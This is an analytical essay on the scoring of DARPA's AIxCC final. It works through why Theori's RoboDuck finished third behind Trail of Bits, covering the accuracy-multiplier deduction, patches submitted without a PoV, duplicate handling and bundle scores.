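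Saving money did not raise a team's score, and Theori left more than three-quarters of both its computing budget and its model credits unspent. Some of that was probably due to the breakdown, since a system that stops working on challenges also stops spending on model requests. Team Atlanta spent $263 per point, used 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model credits, and won easily.

Theori's $151 per point is not comparable to DARPA's figure for the whole field of about $152 per successful task, which could be a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. DARPA put the field's total spending at $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks, but the scoreboard table lists only 431 accurate submissions. DARPA probably also counted working duplicates that earned no points, such as Lacrosse's 1,200 PoVs for one flaw. The cost per accurate submission was about $830 for the field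 and $420 for Theori.

On the podcast, Carney said the scoreboard accurately reflected how the teams performed in the competition, but was "not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today". Part of his job was to persuade people to adopt all seven systems, so he had reason to be generous. Still, a system that proved 41 vulnerabilities finished sixth because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

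## Why Theori finished behind Trail of Bits

Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits until the organisers applied the accuracy multiplier, the penalty for wrong submissions. The category scores and totals on Carney's scoreboard give the arithmetic:

| | Theori | Trail of Bits | Theori's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points before the deduction | 227.00 | 219.99 | 7.01 |
| Deduction | 16.32 | 0.64 | – |
| Final score | 210.68 | 219.35 | −8.67 |

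The deduction cost Theori $1.5 million, the difference between DARPA's second and third prizes. Theori would still have come second if it had lost up to 7.65 points, a little under half of what it did lose.

No team lost more points to the multiplier than Theori, although Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse lost a larger share of their smaller totals. Theori's bad patches also reduced the value of its good PoVs and bundles. Figures from Zhang and colleagues show that Theori lost about 8.7 points from its patch score and about 3.8 each from its PoV and bundle scores.

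### Accuracy by type of submission

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many submissions of each type were accurate. The last row is the official overall figure from the scoreboard.

| | Theori | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| PoVs | 61.8% of 55 | 90.3% of 31 |
| Patches | 31.7% of 63 | 79.2% of 24 |
| SARIF assessments | 62.5% of 7 | 100% of 1 |
| Bundles | 89.5% of 19 | 100% of 19 |
| Official overall accuracy | 44.44% | 89.33% |

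Patches were the main problem, since Theori submitted 63 to score with 20.

The counts for Theori do not match its official accuracy of 44.44%. They add up to 76 accurate submissions out of 144, or about 53%. The same calculation for Trail of Bits gives 67 out of 75, which matches its official 89.33%. Theori's official figure would fit 76 accurate submissions out of 171, so the organisers and the researchers probably agree on how many of Theori's submissions were accurate but differ by 27 on how many were inaccurate. Neither group has explained the difference.

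Putting the official figure straight into the formula also gives the wrong deduction. Team Atlanta did this after the final and got a multiplier of about 0.90 for Theori, which would have meant a loss of nearly 22 points. Each challenge had its own multiplier, however, and Theori actually lost 16.3 points, or 7.2%. For Fuzzing Brain, using a single multiplier underestimates the loss. Its overall accuracy of 53.77% would have meant a deduction of 4.6%, but it lost 8.1% of its points.

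### Theori's policy on patches without a PoV

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a blog post written just before the results and based on interviews with the teams, reports that Theori had worked out a mathematical model for submitting patches without a PoV. The model allowed up to two such patches for every patch that a PoV had confirmed. According to Zhang and colleagues, who had the code, RoboDuck also waited at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a PoV, and submitted one only if its PoV-tested patches had been succeeding.

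Waiting lost Theori less than 0.4 of a point in a six-hour delta scan, and in that time RoboDuck might find a PoV to test the patch with.

The guesses themselves were cheap too, in small numbers. Suppose a system has an accurate PoV, patch and bundle in a challenge, worth 12 points together, and then adds patches that fix nothing:

| Wrong patches added | Accuracy | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12.00 |
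| 2 | 60% | 11.69 |
| 6 | 33% | 9.63 |
| 12 | 20% | 7.08 |

Two wrong guesses at a patch lower the score by 0.31 points. If one of the two fixes another flaw, it adds about 5.6 points, so the pair is worth submitting whenever the chance of that is above roughly 5%. Twelve wrong patches lower the score by nearly 5 points, close to what a good patch adds.

According to Team Atlanta, three of Theori's guesses, the patches it submitted without a PoV, were correct. If all three scored, they earned between 9 points, their value at the deadline, and 17.4, the most possible after a 45-minute wait. Without them, Theori would have had at most 218 points before any deduction and would have finished behind Trail of Bits even with perfect accuracy. A ban on patches without PoVs would therefore not have won Theori second place.

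Guesses within the limit should not have lost Theori second place either. Zhang and colleagues write that the teams that submitted such patches limited how many they submitted in each challenge. If RoboDuck made two wrong guesses for every confirmed patch, and each confirmed patch scored along with its PoV and bundle, its accuracy would have been at least 60% in every challenge and the deduction at most 2.6%, or 5.8 points. Theori would then have come second with about 221 points. The real deduction was nearly three times as large, so either RoboDuck exceeded the limit in at least one challenge or much of the deduction came from other mistakes.

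### Explanations for the mistakes

Team Atlanta attributes Theori's low accuracy to patching without PoVs, which Team Atlanta had itself decided against after internal tests. The other teams' results seem to support this. Only Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse submitted patches without PoVs. Between 23% and 33% of each team's patches were accurate, compared with 75% to 100% for the other four finalists, and the three teams had the largest percentage deductions.

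But the same three teams also lacked a safeguard against duplicates. The other four teams' systems each calculated a small set of patches that would stop all known crashes, and submitted only those. Trail of Bits' system, for example, repeated the calculation whenever it found a new PoV. Because there were only seven teams, and the same three differed from the rest in both respects, it is impossible to separate the effects of guessing and duplicates using the accuracy figures. Lacrosse's figure is also based on just three patches.

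Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation. They report from the organisers' database that the invalid patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suggest that the likely cause was a strategy such as generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly, but they word this as a guess.

This is a reasonable guess because RoboDuck started patching before it had a PoV. If Infer and a language model described a flaw in different terms, and RoboDuck failed to match the two reports, it could write two patches for the same flaw. Theori knew that duplicate patches lowered the multiplier, and RoboDuck had some protection against them. For instance, it sorted fuzzer crashes partly by which existing patches stopped them, but that would not have helped with a flaw that nothing had yet triggered.

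Duplicates may not explain the 43 wrong patches, though, because Zhang and colleagues say their counts of submissions leave duplicates out. If they left out only duplicate PoVs, which the organisers did not penalise, duplicates could still be the explanation. If they left out duplicate patches as well, the 43 must have failed for some other reason.

The bursts still explain the size of the deduction better than the policy does. The policy could account for the number of patches, since 21 confirmed patches and 42 guesses make 63. But guesses spread out in that ratio would have led to too small a deduction. A large deduction requires many mistakes in challenges where the team had a lot of points, and a burst in a challenge with several solved flaws would produce them. The guesses may well have been part of the bursts, so both explanations could be right. Elsewhere in the study, Zhang and colleagues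 blame Theori's "aggressive strategy".

Neither explanation accounts for Theori's failed PoVs. By the study's count, Theori submitted 21 PoVs that did not score and counted against it, almost a third of its mistakes, while Trail of Bits submitted three. RoboDuck had checked that its agents' PoVs crashed the program, so it is unclear why so many failed when the organisers ran them.

Rival teams may also have lowered Theori's score by defeating its patches. A patch had to stop every team's PoVs for a flaw, and Trail of Bits wrote before the results that its strategy included submitting PoVs that might break other teams' patches. It could try this without losing points because duplicate PoVs carried no penalty. How many of Theori's patches failed this way is unknown.

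Zhang and colleagues include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, but nobody from Theori. Still, their criticism of Theori's patches seems unlikely to be an attack on a rival, because it applies equally to Fuzzing Brain, whose patch accuracy was lower. The researchers also held discussions with all seven finalists and let the teams review the relevant passages before submitting the study, so Theori had a chance to object, though it may not have agreed with them.

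Theori gave no reason for the deduction in its own account of RoboDuck, published on the day of the results. It said the main failures the team had needed to fix were in the supporting code rather than the overall approach. Poor handling of duplicates would fit that description, but so would many other faults. Tyler Nighswander did not mention accuracy on DARPA's podcast. He and a colleague had discussed the patching strategy in CTF Radiooo's *Theori's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), a podcast interview released on 15 July, more than three weeks before the results.

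### The bundle score

Before the deduction, Theori's bundles earned 11.72 points fewer than Trail of Bits'. Part of the difference came from Theori's two wrong bundles, each linking a PoV to a patch. Under DARPA's formula, each took away at most 4 points, so leaving both out would have added no more than 8 points to Theori's score, just under the final gap of 8.67.

The actual loss was probably much smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight wrong bundles across all teams failed because the patch did not work. Such a bundle loses at most 1 point. Only one of Theori's two can have been the exception, so together they lost at most 5 points. Dropping them would also have improved Theori's accuracy slightly, but hardly by enough to make up the other 3.67 points.

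The correct bundles Theori lacked mattered more. Trail of Bits linked all 19 of its scoring patches to PoVs, while Theori linked 16 of its 20 and had no PoV for three of the other four. At the average values of Theori's PoVs and patches, a correct bundle was worth about 3.6 points. Three more would have added 10.8, most of the difference between the teams' bundle scores. A 7.2% deduction would still have left about 10 points, enough for second place without any improvement in accuracy.

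Theori also gained little from the SARIF reports. Adding one to a correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned 3 extra points each time. Team Atlanta did this seven times, Trail of Bits once, and Theori never, although Theori earned 2 points for linking a report to a patch alone.
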